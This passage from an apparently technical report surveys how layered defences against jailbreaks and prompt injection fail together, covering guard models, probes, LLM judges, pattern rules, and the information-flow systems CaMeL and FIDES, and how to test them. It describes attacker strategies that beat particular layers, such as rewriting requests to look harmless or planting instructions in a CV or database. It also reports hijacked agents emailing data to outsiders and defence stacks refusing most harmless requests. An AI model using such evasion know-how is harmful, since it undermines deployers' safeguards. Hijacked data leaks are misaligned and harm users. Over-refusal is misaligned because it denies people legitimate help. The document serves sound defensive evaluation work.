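| Refusal-priming prompt | Cannot block | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Cannot block | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

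The likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of 1 with each other because both let all 800 prompts through. The model gave the same answers as it would have without them, so their results were identical. Counting blocks instead of breaches would have left φ undefined, as it was for the hidden emoji text that got past all six injection detectors. Counting breaches makes φ calculable, but all the variation behind it comes from the model, so the φ of 1 isn't evidence that the two defences share a weakness.

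For most pairs, φ could therefore be predicted from how strongly each layer's results correlated with the undefended model's. In the eighteen pairs where at most one layer changed how the model generated its answer, φ was within 0.04 of the smaller of these two correlations.

The same problem affects evidence of transfer. The table below shows some of the results, arranged by the search that produced the prompts and the layer that received them.

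| Prompts made against | Likelihood filter | Priming prompt | Aggregator | Guard model | No layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 68% | 71% | 58% | 2% | 68% |
| Priming prompt | 73% | 79% | 64% | 1% | 73% |
| Aggregator | 74% | 61% | 60% | 1% | 74% |
| Guard model | 78% | 76% | 55% | 3% | 78% |
| No layer | 76% | 68% | 54% | 1% | 76% |

Prompts made against the guard model breached the likelihood filter 78% of the time. The last column is also 78%, so the filter did nothing. Without that column, a tester might report that attacks on a guard model transfer well to a likelihood filter. Across the full set of results, the layer that received the prompts accounted for 97.7% of the variation, and the search that produced them for 0.7%. With the guard model excluded, prompts did only slightly better against the layer they were made for (71.7%) than against the others (69.5%).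 The priming prompt was the main exception, with a gap of about nine points.

The number of prompts a layer blocks also doesn't show how much protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with no layer was 0.965, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, and its φ with no layer was 0.520, so it stopped prompts that would otherwise have succeeded.

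The researchers ran this test only once on Vicuna, so they don't know how much φ would vary between runs. When they sent 700 prompts to the same layers a second time, 6.3% of the responses differed, apparently because the computer had grouped the prompts differently and a tiny rounding difference had changed which word was chosen. The finding that two layers blocked nothing does not depend on this variation, but small differences between pairs might.

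### The assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the layers as one system in which any layer could block a prompt. They compared the breach rate with an estimate from the separate tests. The estimate counted a request as a breach only if every layer had failed on it when attacked alone. Because the guard model did nearly all the blocking, they also tested the stack without it.

| Stack on Vicuna | Measured | Estimated from separate tests | Best single layer |
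|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six layers together beat the strongest single layer by 7 percentage points, less than the 17 predicted from the separate tests. Multiplying the six breach rates would have predicted a combined rate of about 14%, but the measured rate was 57%. Much of that error comes from counting the model's own refusals six times. This is an easy mistake to make with published attack success rates, which usually include the effect of the model's refusals.

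In every stack without the guard, more attacks succeeded than the separate tests predicted. Pooled over three runs, the gap for the six layers has a p-value of 0.0018. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to layers interacting when combined, but luck in the search could explain much of this one. Given the baseline φ of 0.62, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, although each succeeds on 74%. A tester who treated those two runs as two layers would report a 7-point improvement even though no defence had been added. The gaps for the four pairs are similar, at 7 to 9 points. With six separate searches, there are more chances for one of them to miss a request that the attacker could have broken. Under either explanation, the estimate from separate tests makes the stack look safer than it is, so the practical advice to test the whole system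 stands.

Separate tests may not always err in the same direction. In an earlier version of the study, they predicted that 19% of requests would breach the six layers, but the search against the assembled stack never found a prompt that got past all six at once. The token-anomaly check was stricter in that version, with a breach rate of 35%. When several layers actually restrict the attacker, a single prompt that gets past all of them may be much harder to find than a separate prompt for each.

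On Llama-2, the six layers again did worse than estimated, with a breach rate of 6.3% compared with an estimate of 1.3%. The priming prompt alone did about as well, at 5.3%. None of the 300 attempts against all seven layers succeeded, but the unprotected model's breach rate was only about 15%, and the guard alone reduced this to 1.3%.

### Harmless requests that the stack refused

JailbreakBench pairs its harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. Vicuna refused 8 of the harmless requests without any layer. With one layer added, the number refused ranged from 8 with the likelihood filter or the token-anomaly check to 39 with the priming prompt. With the guard model, it was 26.

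Across the separate tests, at least one layer led to a refusal on 60 of the 100 requests. If the layers had refused independently, the figure would have been 81, so they tended to refuse the same requests. This overlap helps a deployer because a layer that makes different mistakes from the others, though it may catch more attacks, also turns away people the others would have let through.

The assembled stack refused 83 harmless requests, including all 60 that individual layers had refused and another 23 that none had. Luck in a search cannot explain the extra 23, because nobody was optimising the harmless requests and the number was the same in all three runs. Here the layers did interact. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the aggregator changes the user's text, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The probes then read activations that the model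 produced from this altered input.

On Vicuna, the guard model alone protected almost as well as the full stack. Its breach rate was 3%, compared with 2% for the full stack, and it refused 26 harmless requests, compared with 83.

The harmless requests resemble harmful ones by design, so a recruiter should not expect an assistant with these layers to refuse 83% of ordinary email. The middle probe blocked 1.8% of ordinary instructions but caused refusals on 26% of these lookalike requests. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the stack refused 398 of 400. With ordinary email too, a deployer cannot calculate the stack's refusal rate from the layers' separate rates.

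### A different attacker reverses the ranking

Against the genetic search, the guard model looks like the only layer worth keeping. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt. This attack evaluated a median of 24 candidates per request, a thirtieth as many as the genetic search, and succeeded against the unprotected model 22% of the time, compared with 74% for the genetic search.

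The attacking model was stronger against the guard, whose breach rate rose from 3% to 19%. The researchers explain that the genetic search surrounds a request with sentences that the guard flags as an attempted jailbreak, whereas the attacking model rewrites the request itself until it looks harmless. The difference is similar to that between a CV containing an obvious command to the AI and one containing an ordinary business request, as in EchoLeak.

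Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard is still useful, since 81% of these attempts failed against it. But 78% failed with no layer at all. The guard probably contributes more than this 3-point difference suggests, because searches against a layer start from the prompts of earlier searches. Still, it was no longer exceptional under this attacker. The priming prompt, which had made no difference to the genetic search, now had the lowest breach rate of any layer, 7%. A deployer who relied on only one of the two tests would therefore have chosen different layers depending on which test it was.

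The result about pairs did replicate with the second attack. Two runs of that attack against the unprotected model had an average φ of 0.296, which is the baseline. The fifteen pairs ranged from 0.033 to 0.326, and only one was above the baseline, by 0.030. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the association. Under both attacks, therefore, the experiment cannot detect weaknesses specific to a pair, although the two attacks gave different results about which layers are strong.

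### How far the graders can be trusted

All the breach rates depend on an automated grader. When the researchers gave it the same prompts twice, its verdict changed on 4.7% of them. A second grader from another company agreed with the first on 78% to 87% of a sample from each run. The first grader also returned a refusal instead of a verdict on 240 of about 8,000 responses, and the second grader counted 167 of those as breaches. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have understated the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points per layer.

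One of the researchers labelled 618 responses by hand, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the grader's verdict. The grader had found only 69% of the breaches the researcher found. Replacing the grader's verdicts with the human labels where they existed lowered the baseline from 0.620 to 0.594 and left no pair above it. Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between a 3% breach rate and a 74% one, but they could easily change the ranking of the five layers whose breach rates lie between 72% and 75%.

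Other studies suggest that such disagreement is common. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared graders with human verdicts on 596 responses. Three general language models found between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks, while a classifier trained for the task found 97% but raised more false alarms. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight graders received the same responses and instructions, and one labelled none of the 900 responses as compliant. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no consistent connection between individual graders' scores and human ratings of responses to attacks. Breach rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even if the requests are the same.

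### Weak targets and strong layers

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used the same 100 requests, and their results indicate how weak the main target, Vicuna, is. By asking plainly, up to five times, they got harmful answers to 58% of the requests from Vicuna, compared with 4% from Llama-2 and 5% from Claude Sonnet 4. Alotaibi and Ahmed could measure correlations on Vicuna because so many attacks on it succeed. The defence layers also get little help from the model itself.

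Choosing a stronger model does not solve this, because an attack that almost never succeeds produces too few breaches to calculate a stable φ. This happened on Llama-2 and with every pair that included the guard. The method therefore works best on weak defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that finding a measurement that stays informative against effective layers is an open problem. An attack that sometimes succeeds on a stronger target might help. Luo and Han tested one that disguises the request inside a template, and it succeeded on 60% of the requests to Claude Sonnet 4 within 36 tries.

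Layers that work better may also combine better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines probes with a separate classifier. The two seemed to pick up different signals, and together they could resist more attacks than either could alone. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it compared the probes and classifier on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Still, the two probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed trained were poor examples of their kind. Neither blocked any prompts in the genetic attack on Vicuna, and the early probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

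The choice of layers also limits the study. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which evaluates checks on agents' actions, points out that only one of the seven layers is an LLM judge and none is a handwritten rule. A stack for the recruiter's assistant would probably include both a rule that checks where an email goes and a judge that reads its contents.

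## Pattern rules and model judges for agent actions

In October 2026, Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire tested a stack of five layers in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. One layer is a set of 174 handwritten rules that each look for a pattern in the text, and the other four are LLM judges. Yang gave each layer the same 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a safe system should block, and counted how often the layers missed the same ones.

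The layers in this experiment check proposed actions, such as a command that deletes a database or publishes a password, and never receive the injected text. The set-up follows *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026), which tests safeguards by skipping the agent's reasoning and submitting tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken control of the agent.

As with an output filter, the wording of the injection therefore matters much less. But a hijacked agent writes the text of the action, so it could include a message for the judge.

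The layers also receive no information about the user's request, so they can only stop actions that look dangerous in themselves. They would probably approve an invitation to an unqualified candidate, because it looks like any other invitation.

The rules come from *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), an earlier system for checking agents' actions. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each layer can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review. The figures below count review as a catch unless noted.

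Yang calculates miss rates from each layer's verdict alone, so, unlike Alotaibi and Ahmed's breach rates, they do not depend on how a protected model responds.

### Two pairs of layers

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each missed 10.5%.

| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
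| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus missed 59 actions. Of those, Haiku also missed 29 (49%), while the rules missed 7 (12%). A developer who already uses Opus would therefore gain much more from adding the rules than from adding Haiku, although Haiku is more accurate on its own.

The other pairs follow the same pattern. The correlation φ between the rules and each judge ranges from −0.04 to 0.04, and φ between pairs of judges ranges from 0.15 to 0.60.

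### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of equally good, independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, let g = √(p₁p₂), their geometric mean. If n independent layers each miss a share g of actions, their joint miss rate is gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate P and solving for n gives:

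n = ln P / ln g

For the two pairs in the table:

- Rules and Opus: g = √(0.1339 × 0.1054) ≈ 0.1188, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188 ≈ 2.06.
- Haiku and Opus: g = 0.1054, so n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32.

Two independent layers score exactly 2. The rules and Opus score slightly more because they missed 7 of the same actions, and about 8 would be expected if their misses were independent. Haiku and Opus together are worth about a third of a layer more than either one alone.

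A pair whose misses overlap completely does not always score 1. In the earlier example of a detector that misses 10% and a rule layer that misses 50%, including everything the detector misses, n is ln 0.1 / ln 0.224, or about 1.54. Yang calls this minimum the floor:

floor = ln(smaller miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 when both layers have the same miss rate and rises as their rates move apart. It is 1.06 for the rules paired with Opus and 1.00 for Haiku paired with Opus, so it explains very little of the difference between the two pairs' scores.

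The floor matters more for a weak blocklist of 50 patterns that Yang also tested, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Its pairs with the judges scored 1.91 to 1.97, close to the 2 that indicates independence, largely because their floors were already 1.83 to 1.88. To allow for this, Yang also reports (n − floor)/(2 − floor), which is 0 for complete overlap and 1 for independence. The rules and Opus score 1.06 on this scale, and Haiku and Opus score 0.32.

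### A judge from another vendor

Pairs combining GPT-5.5 with an Anthropic judge scored between 1.40 and 1.57 equivalent layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic judges. This small advantage may not come from using judges from different companies. GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings, and it asked for human review far more often than the other judges, which lowered its apparent miss rate.

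Yang therefore ran a fifth judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 431 of the dangerous actions and recorded which model answered each request. DeepSeek scored 1.31 to 1.43 when paired with each of the other four judges, and 1.84 when paired with the rules. When Yang counted review as a miss, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 scored only 1.26, although they come from different companies. Yang concludes that switching to another vendor's model did not restore independence, which fits the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found in multiple-choice answers.

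### Better rules that caught nothing new

A layer's own miss rate also poorly predicted how much it added to other layers. Yang took each possible set of three judges, found the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many of them a further layer caught. The table sums these counts across the four sets, so it can count the same action more than once.

| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | New catches, if review is a catch | New catches, if review is a miss |
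|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 13.4% | 31 | 86 |
| Rules with a cloud-security pack | 10.0% | 31 | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average miss rate) | 9.9% | 21 | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 9 |

The extra cloud-security rules cut the rule layer's misses by a quarter, catching 19 more dangerous actions. They did not improve the stack as a whole, because every set of three judges had also caught all 19. A security team that measured only the rule layer would have seen a clear improvement.

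The extra rules made the layers look less independent. On the cloud actions, the number of equivalent layers for the rules and Haiku fell from 2.03 to 1.81, although the two actions that both missed were the same as before. The rules now caught more of the actions that were easy for the judges, so the actions Haiku also missed made up a larger share of the rules' remaining misses. The number of equivalent layers therefore describes how two layers' failures overlap and does not measure how safe the stack is.

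### Why independence is not enough

The 13.4% miss rate is an average over three collections with very different results. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two collections, but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud accounts, software pipelines and other areas that the default rules did not target. Even the 6% figures make the rules look better than they are, because the rules were tuned on one of those collections and the project team added more rules when actions in the other exposed gaps.

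A second *AgentTrust* report (Yang, 2026) offers an explanation. Pattern rules work well when a threat has a recognisable form, such as a command that wipes a disk, but badly when the danger depends on intent. For example, a command that copies files to online storage could be a backup or a theft. On the same cloud collection, the rules were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% to 85.2% for the judges.

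How much an independent layer helps still depends on how good it is at the task. Suppose a judge misses 10%:

- Independent rules that miss 6% reduce the joint miss rate to 0.6%.
- Independent rules that miss 53% reduce it only to 5.3%.
- A second judge that misses 10%, with a φ of 0.43, reduces it to about 4.9%.

In an unfamiliar domain, the independent rules can thus be slightly less useful than a second judge that shares many of the first judge's failures. Yang's direct comparisons support this. When review was counted as a miss, the rules and a judge together did significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons on the collection for which the team had added rules. On the cloud collection, they did better in only one of 12.

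The joint miss rates above apply only to a stack that runs both layers on every action. The original AgentTrust calls its judge only when the rules give an ambiguous result, so the judge cannot correct the mistake when the rules clearly allow a dangerous action.

### How strong the evidence of independence is

Yang did not establish that the rules and judges are independent. The rules shared only 2 to 10 misses with each judge, so the estimates of their joint miss rates are imprecise. For the rules and Opus, the measured joint miss rate of 1.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

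Yang tested for independence with an odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed with its odds of missing one that the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang decided in advance to count a pair as independent if its 90% interval lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. The narrowest interval, for the rules and Sonnet, was 0.36 to 1.35, and the widest, for the rules and GPT-5.5, was 0.31 to 10.02. Three of the pairs had too little data to pass even if their ratio had been exactly 1.

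A second test required the absolute value of φ to be below 0.30. All four pairs that included the rules passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which had an odds ratio of 8.5 and clearly tended to fail together. Yang discarded the test, as planned if this happened. The limit of 0.30 was also a weak choice because it came from the earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, and they have since replaced that version's figures.

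Combining the three collections may make the rules look more independent of the judges than they are. In the combined data, the odds ratios between the rules and the judges run from 0.72 to 2.19. When Yang compared actions only with others in the same collection, the ratios rose to between 1.74 and 3.96. None of these is statistically significant, but all four are above 1, which suggests that the rules and judges tend to miss the same actions. Combining collections can hide such a link if the rules do badly on a collection where the judges do well.

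Yang got a less favourable result when testing the rules and three Anthropic judges on another team's data, the risky commands in the public benchmark RedCode-Exec. On the 558 commands that all three judges assessed, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%, counting "review" as a miss. On the scale from complete overlap (0) to independence (1), pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, only about midway, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other. But with miss rates this high, at least 37% of the commands had to get past both the rules and the best judge, however little their misses overlapped.

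The pattern in Yang's own data reappeared when the Anthropic judges reassessed all the actions. In that run, with review counted as a miss, the rules and one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18 layers, and two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37. Individual error rates were much less stable. One version of Sonnet raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, although an older run recorded as the same version had raised only 6. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5. Yang noticed because the software recorded which model answered each call.

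### Why the judges overlap

The judges may share misses because some actions are hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To estimate this effect, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 53.9% of the pair's excess joint misses if review counts as a catch and 61.8% if it counts as a miss. When Yang added the rules to the score, these shares fell to 31.8% and 48.1%, because the rules' misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for judges.

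Difficulty therefore accounts for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the overlap, depending on choices that can't be settled from the data. The rest is not necessarily due to a weakness the judges share, because a better measure of difficulty might explain more of it. Yang also checked whether the judges tended to miss the same disguised commands, such as encoded ones. Pairs of judges missed these commands together less often than other actions of similar difficulty, but no pair had more than three such joint misses.

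### Whether "send to review" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 chose human review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and each of the other layers chose it for between 2 and 17. Five of Yang's conclusions depended on how human review was counted.

| Result | Review is a catch | Review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
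| Comparisons that significantly favour the rules and a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| New catches when GPT-5.5 joins the three Anthropic judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 and one Anthropic judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls these reversals, although some are only changes of degree. Each time, counting review as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. The choice also affects which combination of defences a developer would choose. If review counts as a catch, the four judges together missed 5 of the 560 actions, and three of the four pairs that combine the rules with one judge missed more. If review counts as a miss, the four judges together missed 19, more than any of those pairs.

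The right count depends on what happens after the judge sends an action to human review. Review may well stop dangerous actions if a careful person examines each one before it runs, but it stops nothing if nobody is available and the system eventually lets the action through. On the generous count, a judge that sent every action to review would have a miss rate of zero, even though the human reviewers would be making every decision. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so reports both counts.

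### Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack

A pattern rule is deterministic, but it still has to recognise a dangerous action from the action's text. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, instead limit actions based on where information came from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as an email, and extracts information from it, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of information with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The privileged model never reads the email, so an instruction in the email cannot add a step to the program.

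*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the labelling system mentioned in connection with EchoLeak, whose planning model works step by step. FIDES replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable, so the model can pass an email to another tool without reading it. If the model does read untrusted text, its later decisions also count as untrusted, and the policy can block consequential actions.

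These limits do not protect every decision. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to invite all qualified applicants. The invitation is already part of the plan, so the candidate's hidden line only has to make the quarantined model report that the candidate is qualified. FIDES can restrict that model to a yes or no answer, but the attacker only needs a yes to get an interview. A stricter policy could stop the invitation from depending on the CV, but then the assistant couldn't do the task.

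Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections, after they excluded results that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, and with the checks it carried out none. The cost was a large drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
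|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with the same checks. But average task completion over the four settings fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model. FIDES makes extra calls to a language model, which take time and cost money. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES to developers in May 2026.

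Other policies may block fewer legitimate tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy through a different system and compared it with a policy that checks where each tool call's arguments came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both, but the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks with FIDES's policy and 62.5% with the other. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tries to help the agent complete more tasks by telling the planning model about the policy, so that it can avoid steps the policy would block.

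*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also independently tested ten defences, including CaMeL, on five models against an adaptive attacker, which used a language model to revise injections over six rounds based on how often earlier ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest drop in ordinary task completion on four of the models. On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% succeeded after adaptation. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but 7.7% of the adapted attacks on GPT-4o mini still succeeded.

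The protection from CaMeL and FIDES depends on correct labels. In the FIDES experiment, Costa and colleagues gave an untrusted label to every kind of field that AgentDojo attacks used, so no injection could arrive with a trusted label. A company would have to decide which sources to trust. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector clears it, but they warn that relying on such detectors would weaken the guarantees. Any malicious email that the detector missed would then pass the later policy checks as trusted data.

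Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers had not set a policy on who could receive the data, which might have stopped the email.

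On a wider set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, the rate fell to 0.0%. The agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

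## How to test whether two guardrails fail independently

A company has to measure how far two layers overlap in its own stack, because the overlap depends on the attacks, the thresholds and the model behind them. For example, the recruiter's company might test its detector and its judge with emails that try to get an unqualified candidate invited to interview.

1. Fix the settings. The tester writes down the model versions, the thresholds, whether "send to review" counts as a catch, and the highest joint miss rate the company would accept. Someone who chooses these after seeing the results can pick whichever look best.
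2. Run every email with no defence and keep those that produce an invitation. This supplies the baseline that Alotaibi and Ahmed found essential, and it removes emails that would have failed anyway. Models do not always respond the same way twice, so each email needs several runs.
3. Give the same emails to every layer with blocking switched off. If the detector really blocks, the judge never receives the emails that the detector caught, and nobody learns whether it would have caught them too. If a sanitizer comes first, the judge should assess both the original and the cleaned version.
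4. Record every verdict and score, and which model version produced it. Do the same for a set of harmless emails, to count false refusals at the same settings.
5. Count the emails that both layers missed, calculate a 95% interval for the joint miss rate, and compare it with the product of the two miss rates.
6. Attack the assembled stack, with blocking switched on and an attacker who adapts. Layers can interact, and Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around their classifiers could create effective jailbreaks. A test of the layers alone would not reveal such bugs.

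The test emails must not contain wording that reveals their labels. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, each action came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the danger. Yang blanked the descriptions before the judges assessed the actions.

### How many emails the test needs

Joint misses are rare if the layers work well, so even a large test can contain very few of them. If the detector and the judge each miss 10% of 300 emails and their misses are independent, 3 emails should get past both. The table shows the expected number of joint misses at three levels of correlation, with the range that chance would produce about 95% of the time.

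| φ | Joint miss rate | Joint misses in 300 emails | Joint misses in 3,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 (0 to 7) | 30 (20 to 41) |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 6 (2 to 11) | 57 (43 to 72) |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 14 (7 to 21) | 138 (116 to 161) |

With 300 emails, the tester will usually notice a φ of 0.4 but can easily mistake 0.1 for independence. Three joint misses are consistent with any true joint miss rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, and 2.9% is almost three times the rate expected under independence. Finding no correlation in a small test is therefore weak evidence of independence. The company should instead check that the upper end of that interval is below the limit it set in advance, which is the same reasoning as in Yang's equivalence test.

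Suppose the tester finds no joint misses at all. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of this in n independent emails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 emails gets past both layers, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is 1%, which is only just low enough to match what independence predicts for two layers that each miss 10%. Supporting a claim that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get past both takes about 3,000 emails without a joint miss. For two layers that each miss 1%, independence predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 such emails to support.

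If the judge is expensive to run, the company can save money by running it on only some of the emails. To count joint misses, it needs the judge's verdict only on the emails the detector missed, perhaps 300 out of 3,000. To test for independence, it also needs the judge's verdict on a random sample of the emails the detector caught, so it can compare the judge's miss rates in the two groups.

### Near-duplicates and attacks that nobody recorded

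The 3/n rule treats each email as a separate piece of evidence, but ten rewordings of one email are not ten pieces. If each attack appears in m variants, and r is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same attack, survey statisticians use this correction:

effective number of emails = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 30 attacks have ten variants each and r is 0.5, the 300 emails give about as much information as 55 independent ones. With no joint misses, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is then about 5.5% instead of 1%. The tester cannot estimate r from joint misses when there are none, so the cautious choice is to count only the 30 attacks, which gives a limit of about 10%.

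Repeated attempts on one scenario can be just as redundant. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's account of how it tested the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would have reached about the same rate. Presumably attacks succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios and almost never in others, so most of the 200 attempts added little information.

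A larger problem arises if the company builds its test set from attacks its own layers detected. Suppose 1,000 attacks arrive, each layer misses 100, and 46 get past both. The company's log omits those 46 because it contains only the attacks that at least one layer flagged.

| | All attacks | Attacks in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 954 |
| Missed by the detector | 100 | 54 |
| Missed by the judge | 100 | 54 |
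| Missed by both | 46 | 0 |
| φ | 0.40 | −0.06 |

The log contains no joint misses because it omits attacks that got past both layers. So the two layers appear to complement each other perfectly, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the joint miss rate when the true rate is 4.6%. A longer log would lower the limit further without correcting the error.

The company therefore needs attacks from sources that don't depend on its layers. It can hire testers, trace unexplained invitations back to the emails that caused them, or have people read a random sample of delivered mail. Each source has gaps, since a tester may know only common techniques and a random sample may contain no attacks.

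Cleaning a test set can bias it too. For the collection covering cloud accounts, a person checked the labels of 224 actions and disagreed with 31. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* uses only the actions whose labels that person agreed with. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but if ambiguous actions are also the ones that several layers miss, leaving them out makes the layers' misses look less correlated than they are.

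### What happens to φ when a threshold moves

Changing a layer's threshold can change φ considerably, even with the same layers and attacks. Suppose two layers' scores for attacks each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Only the thresholds differ between the rows below.

| Miss rate of each layer | φ | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
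| 50% | 0.33 | 25% | 33% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 1% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 13 |

As the layers become stricter, φ falls by almost two thirds, but the product of their miss rates goes from slightly below the joint miss rate to a thirteenth of it. Tightening both thresholds makes a company safer, but the old value of φ doesn't apply at the new settings, and the lower value doesn't show that the failures are independent enough to multiply the miss rates.

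If the deployer moves only one threshold, the two miss rates drift apart, and that alone limits φ. When p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is:

maximum φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For example, if one layer misses 10% and the other 20%, φ cannot exceed 0.67. A tester who saves the scores, rather than only "allow" or "block", can recalculate the results for any threshold without running the test again.

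### The multiplication test applied to LlamaFirewall

Meta's LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails for agents, is one of the few systems with enough published figures for a rough test. Its guardrails include Prompt Guard 2, which scans user messages and tool results, and AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal.

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, ran both guardrails over public recordings of ten models doing AgentDojo tasks, with and without an injection. They counted a successful attack as stopped if a guardrail flagged the recording at any point, and an ordinary task as lost if a guardrail flagged it by mistake.

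| Guardrails | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
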